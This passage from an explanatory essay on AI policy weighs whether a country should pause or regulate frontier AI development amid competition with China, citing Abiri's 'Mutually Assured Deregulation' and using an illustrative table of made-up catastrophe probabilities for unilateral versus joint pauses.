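Without an agreement, a country has to decide whether to restrain its own companies. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off", and that authoritarian governments were already using AI against other countries. OpenAI told the US government the same year that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. On this view, a country that holds back its companies only ensures that somebody less careful develops the technology first.

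The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects this reasoning. Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country safer only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down much, and the lead outweighs the dangers that come with it, and he disputes all three conditions. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, so an advantage gained by giving up safety rules may soon disappear. A race without rules also leaves each country more exposed to attacks and accidents involving the other's AI.

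The first point can also count against restriction, because a rival that catches up quickly can overtake quickly during a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that stopping alone would gain the United States about six months before a Chinese company reached the same level. A pact with China that other countries ignored might gain a couple of years. On the second point, much of the research Abiri cites on how rules affect innovation concerns environmental law and may not apply to a halt in training.

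Whether a pause makes catastrophe less likely depends heavily on how much less careful the rival is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the leading country has an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. A pause would cut that risk to 5 percent, but it would also cut the country's chance of being first to 40 percent.

| | Rival's risk is 30% | Rival's risk is 12% |
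|---|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 14% | 10.4% |
| Only the leader pauses | 20% | 9.2% |
| Both pause, and both halve their risk | 7% | 5.2% |

The figures are the total chance of catastrophe. Pausing alone raises that chance if the rival is reckless but slightly lowers it if the rival is nearly as careful. A joint pause gives the lowest chance in both cases. Fear of a reckless rival is therefore a reason to seek an agreement as well as not to pause alone.

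Competition is a much weaker objection to rules that cause little delay. The OpenAI pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, while Amodei puts the American lead at up to a year. Some precautions also help preserve that lead. Better protection for model weights, for example, makes it harder for a rival to catch up by stealing a model that took a company months to train.
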